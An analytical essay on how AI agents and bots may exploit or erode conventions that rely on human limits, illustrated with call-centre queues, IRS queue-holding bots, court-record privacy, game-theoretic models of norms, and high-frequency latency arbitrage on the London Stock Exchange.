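# AI agents and the conventions that depend on human limits

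## How shared systems come to depend on human limits

AI agents are computer programs that pursue a goal over several steps and act on their own, for example by placing orders on an exchange, driving a car, or completing and submitting a form for someone. Most of them work in systems that people built for people, such as markets, roads, booking sites, complaint offices and open websites. These systems often have no written rules about how fast participants may act, how long they may persist, how often they may return or how many places they may occupy at once. People didn't need such rules because they are slow, get tired, give up and can be in only one place at a time. AI agents lack some of these limits, and it is now a practical question how they affect the shared systems they join.

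A telephone queue is a simple case. In one example, a call centre with 50 staff receives 48 calls a minute, each lasting a minute on average, and callers are willing to wait an average of two minutes before hanging up. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*, calculated that about 3.1% of callers give up and that the average wait is 3.7 seconds. If nobody hung up, the average wait with the same staff and traffic would be 20.8 seconds, and one caller in ten would wait longer than 58 seconds, compared with 12.5 seconds when callers can hang up.

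The small share of callers who hang up makes a large difference to the average wait because they leave when the queue is long, which is when a departure helps the most people behind them. If the centre simply received 3.1% fewer calls, the average wait would still be 8.8 seconds.

The arithmetic is short. Let λ be the number of calls that arrive per minute, n the number of staff, μ the number of calls one member of staff finishes per minute, and θ the rate at which a waiting caller gives up (one divided by the average patience). When j people are on the line and j is larger than n, calls leave the system at the rate

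nμ + (j − n)θ.

Staffing fixes the first term. The second grows with the queue, so however heavy the traffic, departures catch up with arrivals at some queue length. If callers never give up (θ = 0), the second term disappears and the queue settles down only if λ is smaller than nμ. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn give the example of a centre whose 400 staff face exactly 400 minutes of work every minute. If callers never give up, the queue grows without end. If their patience averages four minutes, about half of them get an answer at once, the average wait is five seconds, and 2% hang up. The model is simplified, since it treats a caller who rings back as a new arrival, but it shows that the centre can keep up only if some callers hang up, which no rule requires them to do.

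Programs that do not tire of waiting on hold have already been used to keep places in phone queues. The Los Angeles Times' *The IRS can’t handle taxpayers’ calls* (2021) reports that a Florida company named enQ swamped the switchboard of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, with automated calls and sold places near the head of the line to accountants. A client who rang enQ took over a place that a program had been holding. AP reported in early 2022 that the service cost $300 a month or $1,000 a year, and that the company said it cut time on hold by up to 90%. It is uncertain how much this harmed other callers, because the queue was failing anyway. The IRS had answered only 11% of 282 million calls the year before, largely because it was short of staff. Robert Nassau, who directs a tax clinic for people on low incomes, could imagine enQ delaying his callers by a couple of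 days but said he could not tell for certain. The IRS later began a trial on its line for tax professionals that required callers to repeat certain phrases so that speech-recognition software could check for a live person. EnQ then suspended its service on that line, according to Accounting Today's *IRS aims to eliminate 'line-cutting' on Practitioner Priority Service*.

### Agents, conventions and friction

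EnQ's programs were crude, but they count as AI agents in the broad sense of software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its own in a shared system. An agent's user is the person or firm it acts for, in this case the accountant. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans*, distinguish agents from ordinary chatbots and image generators by what they do. A chatbot gives one answer to one question, while an agent has tools to send emails or make financial transactions. A system with both people and agents in it has a mixed population.

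A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people in a group follow because they expect the others to follow it. Driving on the right is the usual example, and it is stable because nobody gains by being the only driver on the left. Waiting one's turn is more fragile, because each person in a queue would do better by jumping it. They stay in place partly because the others would disapprove and partly because getting ahead is difficult.

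Some of that difficulty is friction, the time, effort and annoyance of using a system. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) draw on public administration research to divide the friction of dealing with government into three burdens. People have to learn the rules and find out whether they qualify. They have to comply by filling in forms, finding documents and meeting deadlines. They also bear the psychological burden of explaining their case to yet another official. Software can now reduce each burden by putting the rules into plain language, drafting and attaching the papers, and chasing progress without troubling the user. Small reductions can matter. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services, whose introduction led to a 33% increase in reports.

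### Four human limits

A human limit is a bound on what people can or will do that a system relies on but doesn't state as a rule. Four such limits recur across very different systems.

The first is speed. A site that releases campsite bookings at nine in the morning can give them to whoever comes first, because everyone needs a few seconds to read the page and type. Schneier and Sanders write that AI agents can complete and retry their tasks in milliseconds. A simple script can do this, but an agent that has to read and reason before it acts will take longer.

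Patience is the willingness to sit through a wait or a tedious task within a single attempt, and the call centre depends on callers running out of it. Persistence is the willingness to try again, or to go on to the next stage after a refusal. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, gives an example in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. He asked an AI agent whether his house's council tax band, which sets his local property tax, was fair compared with his neighbours'. The agent reported that his band was higher than all of theirs and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but he reckoned that it could have compared floor areas, collected past sale prices, and written and submitted the appeal, all for about 12 pence and one click from him. This is only his forecast, since he did not let the appeal go ahead. The bother of appealing is still a real obstacle, and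 he thinks it, rather than the law, prevents most such appeals.

The last limit is that a person has only one place in a line and one voice in a consultation. An official who receives a thousand letters can therefore assume that roughly a thousand people cared enough to write. EnQ's business depended on escaping this limit as well as the limit of patience, since its programs held many places in line at once.

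### How a cost does the work of a rule

The US Supreme Court considered a protection of this kind in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee, an organisation that defends journalists, had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission had said that organised crime dominated the family's company. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. According to the Reporters Committee, the journalists sued in 1979 and the case took ten years. By then three of the Medicos had died and the FBI had released their files, but it still withheld the file, or "rap sheet", of the fourth, Charles.

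The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court, which had seen little privacy left to protect because arrests and convictions are public events and most of what such a file contains is on record at some courthouse or police station. In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court adopted the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for facts that are open to the public but very hard to collect. Justice Stevens wrote that there is a vast difference between records that a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations across the country might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. The result was unanimous, according to the Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), although two justices agreed only with the outcome.

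No statute had stopped a reporter from visiting every courthouse in the country, but the work involved had protected the privacy of people like Charles Medico. In 1989 the Court in effect turned that practical protection into a legal one, but only for files that an agency held and a requester asked for. The federal courts later offered a national database of their records online, and in 2011 the First Amendment Coalition described the 1989 decision as eroded by the internet.

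Surden (2007) generalized the point in *Structural Rights in Privacy*. Building on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, he argues that laws, markets, social norms and the physical state of the world all restrain conduct in the same way, by making it more burdensome. Some physical constraints, such as fences, are deliberate, while others are by-products of existing technology, which Surden calls "latent structural constraints". One of his examples is the paper court file. A single case can produce hundreds or thousands of documents, and anyone who wanted a stranger's social security number from them had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through the pages. A determined person could do it, but hardly anyone could do it often, so lawmakers had no need to forbid it.

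The comparison with law fits in one line. Someone who stands to gain b from an act will refrain when

b < c + p·q·s,

where c is the cost of doing the thing, p the chance of detection, q the chance of conviction and s the penalty. Legislators and police work on the product p·q·s, which is the standard measure of deterrence in the economics of crime. Where no law forbids the act, that product is zero and c does all the work. Schmitz and colleagues mention people who file large numbers of meritless court claims. Each claim is one that the person is entitled to file, and together they overwhelm the court. The cost of filing has so far kept such people rare enough for courts to deal with them one by one.

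Surden argues that when an act is difficult or expensive, that barrier is in some ways better than a law, because it prevents the act instead of punishing it afterward and needs no police. But anything that makes the act easier or cheaper removes the protection, often abruptly. He compares this to repealing a privacy law, except that nobody decided to do it.

According to Surden, nobody notices this reliance beforehand because policymakers can read a statute but cannot observe conduct that does not occur, so they have little reason to ask what is holding it back. They usually come to rely on such obstacles by default, so the lack of a law does not mean that anyone chose to leave an interest unprotected. Copyright rules likewise assumed that copying a book was slow and expensive, until photocopiers, personal computers and the internet made it cheap. Surden reads the copy-protection software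 that followed as an attempt to rebuild the lost obstacle deliberately.

Human limits closely fit Surden's description, except that the obstacle lies in the person instead of in paper records. But his argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much any particular limit protects. Surden also concedes that such obstacles block harmless and desirable conduct along with the unwanted kind. This matters a great deal in public services. Loosemore calls the friction that puts off eligible people both unfair and politically convenient, and Schmitz and colleagues cite research finding that some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain such burdens because they hold down demand. In those cases somebody had noticed the limit, and removing it may give people what the law had already promised them.

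### Free-riding, erosion or neither

An agent without one of these limits can affect a convention in several ways. Its user may free-ride, benefiting from the convention while others bear the burden of keeping it. EnQ's clients seem to be free-riders, since a place near the front is worth money only while most callers wait their turn, but a firm verdict needs a stricter test of what counts as exploiting a convention. The convention may also erode, as people who kept it stop doing so or leave. An accountant who subscribes after learning that competitors buy their way forward contributes to this erosion. There may be neither free-riding nor erosion if the agents keep to the convention or the system copes. People may also exploit the agents, as a driver does by cutting in ahead of a car that is certain to brake.

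The evidence comes from very different kinds of agents. Trading algorithms and simple bots have the longest record. They carry out a programmer's instructions, so they are good evidence of what happens to a system when a limit is missing, but not of how an agent with some understanding of the convention would behave. Autonomous vehicles have to deal with people directly on the road, where driving cautiously can depart from custom as much as driving hastily.

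Language-model agents combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools such as a browser, email or the means to run code. They have been in wide use only since about 2025, and there is still little evidence from public systems. Schmitz and colleagues reviewed 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a surge in demand to AI. In almost all of them, a person had used a model to write the text and had done the rest by hand. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were not yet evident. The study selected cases based on these attributions, so it cannot establish how much of any surge AI caused.

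Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) starts from the observation that current institutions rest on assumptions about "the sufficiency of oversight at human speed". The company, which develops the Claude models, expects some institutions to become hybrids of people and agents, and others, where agents win on speed or cost, to have only agents in them. Agents can also be "forked", or copied, at will, which removes the limit on their number. These are the expectations of a firm that sells agents, and its experiments mostly set agents among other agents, with no people present. Unlike older bots, language models have absorbed a great deal of text about norms, reputation and fair dealing, so they might hold back where a trading algorithm would not. But Anthropic thinks the models have inherited the content of human norms without necessarily inheriting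 the disposition to act on them.

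## What it means to exploit a convention

Driving on the right is a stable convention because nobody gains by being the only one to break it, so the user of an AI agent has no reason to want it broken. A queue is fragile because anyone who gets past it is served sooner, which may give the user a good reason to want to get round it.

### Conventions that nobody gains by breaking

The philosopher David Lewis worked out the logic of the driving case. Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, treated a convention as the solution to a coordination problem, a situation in which people do well by fitting their choices together and could do so in more than one way. His account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. A pattern of behaviour R is a convention in a group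 if it is common knowledge there that:

- everyone follows R;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone follow R, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer that everyone follow some other pattern, R′, provided that at least all but one followed that.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version allows for occasional exceptions.

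The fourth condition rules out exploitation. Suppose two people want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's, and each scores 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Once both expect to meet at Luigi's, anyone who goes to Fabio's instead scores 0 rather than 1. Game theorists call this a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who changes their choice alone does worse. Extra speed or patience doesn't change this. A self-driving car gains nothing by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right, and a thousand such cars would only have more collisions.

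Such a convention can still be replaced by another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, review work on committed minorities, groups that stick to an alternative whatever the others do. In controlled experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough to overturn the existing convention, while in theoretical models the threshold ranges from 10% to 40%. In their own simulations, populations of language models had to agree on a word. With one DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could move the population from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Members of a committed minority fail to coordinate with most of the people they meet until the others switch. They accept this loss to change the convention, and do not benefit from the others' compliance with it.

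### Conventions that cost something to keep

Waiting one's turn has a different structure, which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri analyses in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. Her example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Bicchieri calls situations like this mixed-motive games because the players' interests conflict but they can also gain jointly.

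Groups deal with such situations partly through what she calls social norms. A rule is a social norm when enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. For some people the second belief is enough, while others also need to think that somebody might punish or reward them.

A norm of this kind changes what its followers want. In the prisoner's dilemma, a norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third, and cooperating with a defector last. For two such people the dilemma becomes a coordination game, because each wants to match the other. But Bicchieri writes that people go back to playing the original game if they don't expect enough others to comply.

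Software has no such preferences unless somebody builds or trains them in. An agent that counts only its user's payoffs plays the original game against people who are playing the changed one. It can therefore exploit cooperative norms, under which people make some sacrifice by holding back or contributing, in a way that it can't exploit coordination conventions.

Bicchieri admits that these boundaries blur in real life. A trader on an exchange floor who uses the wrong hand signals mainly hurts himself, but a reckless driver endangers others, and people blame him as they would a cheat. One practice can also contain both kinds of regularity. Queueing combines a coordination convention about which end to join with a cooperative norm of waiting one's turn. Philosophers disagree about whether cooperative norms count as conventions. Lewis's definition excludes them, but the economist Robert Sugden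 argues that conventions of reciprocity can develop among people who repeatedly face a prisoner's dilemma, such as two academics who swap houses every summer and leave them tidy.

### Exploiting, free-riding and erosion

Someone exploits a convention when they gain from other people's compliance by doing something the convention left possible only because people could not or would not do it. Others must accept some burden to keep the convention, the gain must depend on their continuing to accept it, and a human limit must have kept the act rare until then. The exploitation need not be intentional. A user who asks an agent for a dinner reservation may have no idea how it got one, and whether to blame the user, the developer or nobody is a separate question.

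Free-riding is the more familiar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people are tempted to free-ride when what they receive depends mainly on what others contribute, when they give up more by contributing than they get back from it, and when their choice has little effect on anyone else's. The contribution may be money, work, or restraint, as when people limit their own pollution. A single free rider often does no noticeable harm. The usual complaint is that free-riding is unfair, since the free rider takes a privilege that is worth having only because the others do not take it.

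A guest who never brings a dish to a shared supper is free-riding, but any guest could do the same, and no human limit is involved. Exploiting a convention usually includes free-riding, but it also involves using an ability that the other participants lack and that the convention depends on nobody having.

Erosion, in which people stop keeping a convention or leave, happens to a whole population over time. Bicchieri distinguishes between a norm that exists and a norm that people follow. People may know a rule and be ready to keep it if others do, even when hardly anyone does. A convention that has eroded in practice may therefore recover if people regain confidence in one another. Erosion can also happen without much exploitation, because it depends on how many others each person believes are complying. In a later chapter, *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014)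 gives "I did not pay my dues because I know nobody pays" as a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm. The excuse is just as reasonable when the person is mistaken about the others.

Exploiting a convention also differs from breaking a written rule and from hacking. Someone who breaks a written rule does wrong under its text, whatever the other participants are doing. If a ticket site allows four tickets per customer, an agent that buys forty under ten names has broken the rule, and objecting to that doesn't require a theory of conventions. Hacking means getting past a barrier, such as a password, that the owner put up to keep people out. A hacker benefits from a weakness in the barrier and would benefit just as much if nobody else showed restraint.

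Exploiting a convention is harder to distinguish from being better at a task. An agent that fills in a form without mistakes gives its user an advantage over people who make them. One useful check is how much of the gain would remain if everyone did the same. Applicants and the office would all benefit if every form were correct, but callers would be no further ahead if they all had programs holding their places in line. The check helps less with time priority, the rule that whoever arrives first is served first, because that rule rewards speed but relied on the limits of human speed to keep the contest tolerable.

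### Four hard cases

When an executive has an assistant wait on hold for an hour, the executive avoids the tedium but pays for the assistant's time. The call still takes up one place in the queue and an hour of one person's time, so holding fifty places would take fifty assistants. The arrangement may be unfair in the ordinary way that money makes life easier, but it doesn't exploit the convention, because the limits on patience and numbers still apply.

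A bot that does the same for a thousand clients escapes both limits. Nobody spends an hour waiting for each place, so the wait no longer discourages anyone. If the bot also dials in before its clients have anything to ask, as enQ's programs did at the US tax agency, a client who takes over a place gets ahead of people who started waiting before that client did. This advantage would disappear if every caller subscribed. By the definition above, enQ's service exploited the queue and its clients were free-riding.

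A milder bot would join the line only when a client had a question and would hold one place for each client, so it wouldn't overtake anyone. But it would never hang up, and a busy call centre relies on some callers hanging up. This is a borderline case, and whether the bot exploits the convention probably depends on how close the centre is to capacity.

The third case is an agent that files a disabled person's valid claim for a benefit. The office may have relied on many eligible people giving up because claiming was difficult, and a rise in valid claims can strain it badly. But the claimant's gain does not depend on other people holding back, because each eligible person would still be entitled to the money if all of them claimed.

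There was also no cooperative norm for the claimant to break. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that when people restrict their own liberty in a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. People who abandon a claim because they can't get through the form have not joined such an enterprise. Robert Nozick objected to Hart that even those who benefit owe nothing if the benefit was forced on them, as when a gang throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. Hart's defenders answer with a village that needs a fence against tigers. Everyone gains more from the fence than the work it takes from them, and nobody can be left outside it, so a villager who refuses to help collect wood seems to act unfairly. Waiting one's turn is fairly close to helping with the fence, but asking disabled people to go without their benefits so that an office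 stays quiet is not.

The last case is an agent that follows every written rule. Suppose it books tables at ten restaurants for the same evening, all with free cancellation, and cancels nine just before the deadline. Few people do this, because making ten bookings is a nuisance and cancelling nine is embarrassing. Restaurants can offer free cancellation only because so few people book this way. The agent has exploited the convention, which depends on restraint that the written rules don't require.

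### A model with 100 participants

A small model shows how these ideas fit together. One hundred people share a system, and each receives 10 times the share of participants who comply with a convention. Complying costs 2. If n people comply, a complier gets

10 × (n/100) − 2,

and an exploiter gets the same without subtracting the 2.

| Compliers | Exploiters | Each complier gets | Each exploiter gets |
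|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8 | – |
| 99 | 1 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 70 | 30 | 5 | 7 |
| 60 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| 59 | 41 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

A complier who starts exploiting saves 2 and loses 0.1 through the lower share, a net gain of 1.9. The other 99 participants lose 0.1 each, or 9.9 altogether, so the group is 8 worse off. Each victim loses too little to complain about. With more than 20 exploiters, even the exploiters get less than the 8 that everyone had at the start, but any one of them who switched back to complying alone would lose another 1.9.

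Now suppose participants can leave and get 4 elsewhere. Compliers do better by leaving once fewer than 60% of participants comply. Each complier who leaves lowers the share of compliers among those who remain, which gives the other compliers a stronger reason to leave. If there were 41 exploiters when the departures began and all of them stayed, they too would get less than 4 once fewer than 28 compliers were left, and the system would no longer be worth joining.

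People comply partly because of the kind of norm that Bicchieri describes, and partly because a human limit makes exploiting take a lot of effort. If a person would have to put in the equivalent of 3 in time and annoyance to gain 1.9, exploiting leaves that person 1.1 worse off, and all 100 comply. If an agent reduces the effort to 0.1, exploiting leaves the person 1.8 better off. The written rules haven't changed and nobody has become less honest, but the convention now depends entirely on people's willingness to keep it.

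The limit on numbers also caps what one person can gain. If each person can hold only one place, compliance falls below 60% only when 41 people each decide to break the convention and put up with the disapproval of the rest. Without that limit, a single user whose agents occupied 41 of the 100 places could push compliance below 60% alone.

The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that all compliers stop at the same level of compliance, whereas Bicchieri expects people to differ over how much compliance is enough. Such differences can make a convention much more fragile. If one complier stops as soon as anyone else does, a second stops when two others have, a third when three have, and so on, a single exploiter is enough to end the whole convention. The model also assumes that one more complier never makes much difference. This is often false in a small group, where a person may be better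 off contributing regardless of what the others do.

### The argument for erosion

The worry that AI agents will wear away shared conventions can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. The convention rests on a human limit.
2. AI agents lack that limit.
3. The agents or their users gain by making use of this.
4. No replacement rule arrives in time.

The conclusion is that the convention erodes. Each premise is open to a serious objection, and so is the inference to the conclusion.

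People keep many conventions that they could easily break, such as queuing at a bus stop, which counts against the first premise. Bicchieri stresses that people often follow norms automatically, without calculating, and sometimes without any threat of punishment. She also points out that when nobody does something, an observer cannot know whether a norm forbids it or something else prevents it without finding out what people believe and expect. The best evidence would come from people who could easily break the convention. If they mostly keep it, the first premise is false for that convention, and agents do not remove anything it depends on.

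The second premise overlooks limits that agents do have, but this objection is weaker than it looks. Running a model costs money, reading and reasoning take time, and a person still has to eat the dinner that an agent books. These limits protect a convention only if the burden of exploiting it is larger than the gain. In the model, an effort of 0.1 gives no protection against a gain of 1.9. Tom Loosemore's estimate of 12 pence for a council tax appeal suggests that some real costs have fallen to about that level.

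Whether agents or their users will act on the third premise depends on how developers build the agents. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that agents that do not recognise norms will weaken the "informal understandings and reciprocal expectations" on which social order depends. It attributes this danger to designs that only optimise an individual's preferences, and proposes "normatively competent" agents instead. These would recognise a norm by noticing shared behaviour that individual desires do not explain, and would consider what would happen if everyone acted as they were about to. The proposal is still a research programme, and it faces a commercial difficulty, since customers may notice that a user whose agent complies gets 2 less, in the model, than a user whose agent does not.

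Agents may even strengthen a convention. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments and mathematical models in which a few artificial agents that always cooperate are enough to stabilise cooperation among people who might otherwise defect. Something similar can happen in the 100-participant model. If compliance has fallen to 50 out of 100, adding 25 agents that always comply brings it to 75 out of 125, or 60%, which is just enough to keep the human compliers from leaving. Han and colleagues warn that such models usually treat artificial agents as independent of one another, while real ones may act together for the companies that own them. Somebody would also have to pay for the 25 agents, whose work would benefit exploiters as much as anyone else.

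The fourth premise seems too pessimistic about people's ability to organise. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share resources such as fisheries or pastures, and found that many prevent overuse without state regulation or private ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which she thought this works. Members have reliable information about costs and benefits, consider the resource important to them, care about a reputation for reciprocity and can talk to one another. They can also monitor and punish one another informally, and they have leaders and have solved some problems together before.

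Small, close-knit groups meet these conditions most easily. The open internet is much less likely to meet them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes independent agents there that serve their own users through ad hoc channels, with no shared protocol or norms and no mechanism for resolving disputes. A platform that hosts its agents is more likely to meet the conditions, because its owner can set rules for all the agents.

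In the model, "in time" means before the forty-first exploiter. In practice, that point may be hard to see coming. Bicchieri hypothesises that norms about private behaviour last longer than others because nobody observes the violations, then decay very quickly once the scale of the violations becomes public. An agent waiting on a phone line or filing a form is about as hard for other users to observe as private behaviour. A convention of this kind might therefore look healthy until shortly before it failed, leaving little time to write a rule.

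Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because none of them specifies how many participants will exploit the convention. With 30 exploiters in the model, compliers get 5, which is much less than 8 but still better than leaving. If nobody else changes course, the convention survives in a poorer state, and may do so indefinitely. The argument therefore also needs the premise that enough people will exploit the convention or react to those who do. Evidence that some people have changed their behaviour would not be enough to establish this. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes a similar point about how institutions form, warning that habits carried over from dealing with machines do not by themselves establish a new one. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) count slow, large-scale erosion as a systemic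 risk alongside sudden failures such as blackouts. But they identify risks from earlier literature and imagined scenarios, so their work helps to show what could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

Another objection is that conventions will erode, but that this is not always a loss. Bicchieri notes that many norms don't benefit society and are hard to remove once established. Some survive even though most people privately dislike them, because each person mistakes the others' compliance for approval. European table manners came to distinguish the aristocracy from everyone else, and footbinding in China became a condition of marriage for all but the lowest classes. An agent that made rules like these easier to ignore would help people. The model can represent a convention worth abandoning. If each participant received only 5 times the share who comply, everyone would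 get 3 under full compliance and would do better to leave and take the 4.

However, erosion can affect good conventions as well as bad ones. A convention is vulnerable to agents when the gain from breaking it far exceeds the effort required, and that gap can be just as wide for a fair queue as for an unfair obstacle.

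## Speed and first-come-first-served rules in trading and booking

The gap between gain and effort is easier to measure for speed than for any other human limit. Stock exchanges use time priority, or first come, first served, to choose between traders who offer the same price. Many parks, theatres and restaurants use the same rule to give out places.

First-come-first-served rules are reasonably fair among people. Someone who arrives ten minutes early has usually made more effort than someone who arrives late. When two people act at almost the same moment, luck largely decides who is first, because nobody reacts to a signal in much less than a fifth of a second and nobody is reliably the quickest. But a program that is a few millionths of a second faster than its competitors wins nearly every close contest, and its owner can build a business on winning them.

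### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists traders' outstanding offers to buy and sell. It ranks these offers by price and then by time of arrival. If Ann offers to sell 500 shares at 100 pence each at ten o'clock, and Ben offers 500 at the same price a minute later, the next buyer gets Ann's shares. Ben can move ahead of Ann by lowering his price to 99 pence.

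Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and to sell and that earn the spread in return. They let someone sell at eleven without waiting for a buyer who arrives at noon. But a market maker takes a risk, because news may change what the share is worth before the firm withdraws its offer, and until then anyone can accept the offer at the posted price. Traders call an offer that doesn't yet reflect the news a stale quote.

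Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trading. Exchanges then moved it onto computers and kept the old rules. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, point out that a computer applies time priority much more literally than a person does. A modern exchange treats time as infinitely divisible and processes messages one at a time. Even if ten firms see the same news at the same instant and respond with identical equipment, the exchange processes one message first, and its sender gets all the profit.

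Latency arbitrage is the profit that traders make by trading against a price that is out of date for a tiny fraction of a second. It relies on public information that all the competitors have. When the price of a contract on the main US share index moves far enough in Chicago, for example, firms around the world race to trade against stale quotes in everything that usually moves with it. A single US share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can make the quotes on all the others stale.

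### A race for one share

A simple example has ten equally fast firms, one of which is a market maker:

1. The market maker offers a share at 100, which is what it is worth.
2. News arrives that makes the share worth 102, and all ten firms see it at once.
3. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. The other nine each send a message to buy at 100.
4. The exchange acts on the first message to arrive. One time in ten this is the cancellation, and nothing else happens. Nine times in ten a rival buys for 100 something worth 102, and the market maker loses 2.

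On average each piece of news costs the market maker 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. It can get this back only from ordinary investors, by charging them more than the share is worth. Suppose 19 ordinary investors buy a share for every piece of news, and let m be the market maker's markup. It earns m from each investor, and each lost race now costs it 2 − m. It breaks even when

19m = 0.9 × (2 − m),

which makes m about 0.09. But the firm also has the choice of swapping places with one of the nine, who each win one race in ten. To be worth its while, making a market has to pay as well as racing does:

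19m − 0.9 × (2 − m) = 0.1 × (2 − m).

This gives a markup of 0.10, so investors pay 100.10 for a share worth 100. Together the 19 investors pay 1.90 extra. This equals the prize the ten firms race for, since the winner buys a share worth 102 for 100.10.

If one firm becomes twice as fast, it wins every race, but if all ten do, none of these numbers changes. Each firm therefore has a good reason to spend money on speed even though the group gains nothing from it. Budish and two other economists, who published the model behind this example in 2015, called the result a socially wasteful arms race. Firms have paid for microwave links between financial centres, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges. By 2021 they were measuring their advantages in millionths and even billionths of a second, compared with thousandths ten years earlier.

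A slow market maker loses every race, so it breaks even when 19m = 2 − m, which also gives a markup of 0.10. Slow firms can therefore keep offering the same price as fast ones, but they make no profit from it.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Latency arbitrage is hard to see in ordinary market data because a standard order book record contains only the trades and cancellations that succeeded. If a firm's order to buy a stale offer arrives too late, the exchange rejects it and the order book doesn't change. A researcher who has only this record sees one trade and can't tell whether anyone else tried to make it.

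Aquilina and colleagues got round this problem by using all the messages between traders and the exchange, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. They obtained the messages from the London Stock Exchange through a legal request, for all the shares in the FTSE 350 index of large British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The exchange had timestamped each message to a millionth of a second. A race occurs when several firms try to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and some succeed while others fail.

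The average share in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange slightly before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order, so at this scale the exchange doesn't reliably serve whoever comes first.

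Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% under a looser definition that counts attempts up to three milliseconds apart. The average race was worth only about £2, and those in the top tenth were worth about £7 or more each. The total is large only because there are so many races. In about a fifth of them, the winner would have lost money at prices one second later.

The races cost other traders little on each trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about 0.5 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent), or about 50 pence on a £10,000 share trade. The average spread in the same data was just over 3 basis points, or a little more than £3, and the researchers calculated that trading would be 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage. Extended to stock markets worldwide, their estimate comes to about $5 billion a year.

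The worldwide figure is much less certain than the London measurements because it extrapolates from one exchange over nine weeks in 2015. Earlier researchers had valued particular trades, but they had no good way to estimate the total. One such trade, between index futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. Without a total, the writer Michael Lewis could call the market "rigged" while a lobbyist for fast traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The London data show that it is far too common to be a myth, but few investors complain because hardly anyone would notice 50 pence on a £10,000 trade.

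Most of the losers are also automated traders. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of losses, so the typical loser is another very fast trader who will win some of the next races. A firm that tries to buy a stale offer and fails has lost little more than the chance of a profit, but the firm whose offer was stale loses real money. The six firms did about 80% of the taking in races but had made only 42% of the offers that were taken, while everyone else had made the other 58%. On balance, money moved from slower firms to the fastest six, and ordinary investors bore part of the cost through wider spreads.

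Whether latency arbitrage exploits a convention is debatable, but it fits the definition well in several respects. The racing firms follow the exchange's rules. They profit from offers that other traders leave open, which a market needs, and they do so at a speed no floor trader had. If every firm only raced, there would be no offers left to take.

However, market makers leave offers open for profit, not out of restraint for the common good. They can charge for the risk, and the fastest of them also race to trade against other people's offers. A caller who waits behind enQ's programs gets nothing in return. Latency arbitrage is therefore a weaker case of exploitation than buying a place in a phone queue, although the investors who pay the markup are in much the same position as the callers.

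### What automated trading gave investors

Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from people to machines, which made these races possible, has on the whole clearly reduced the cost of trading. One study they cite, by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), examined the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 switch from clerks to software for publishing the best current prices. The exchange made the switch for some shares before others, which let the researchers compare the two groups. Algorithmic trading increased and spreads narrowed, mainly for the shares of large companies.

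A market maker's markup has to cover its losses from stale quotes. Software reduces those losses, and so allows a smaller markup, because it can watch many related prices at once and correct an offer long before a clerk could, without a large staff. Investors would have gained even more if only market makers had become faster, but the firms that race against them bought the same technology.

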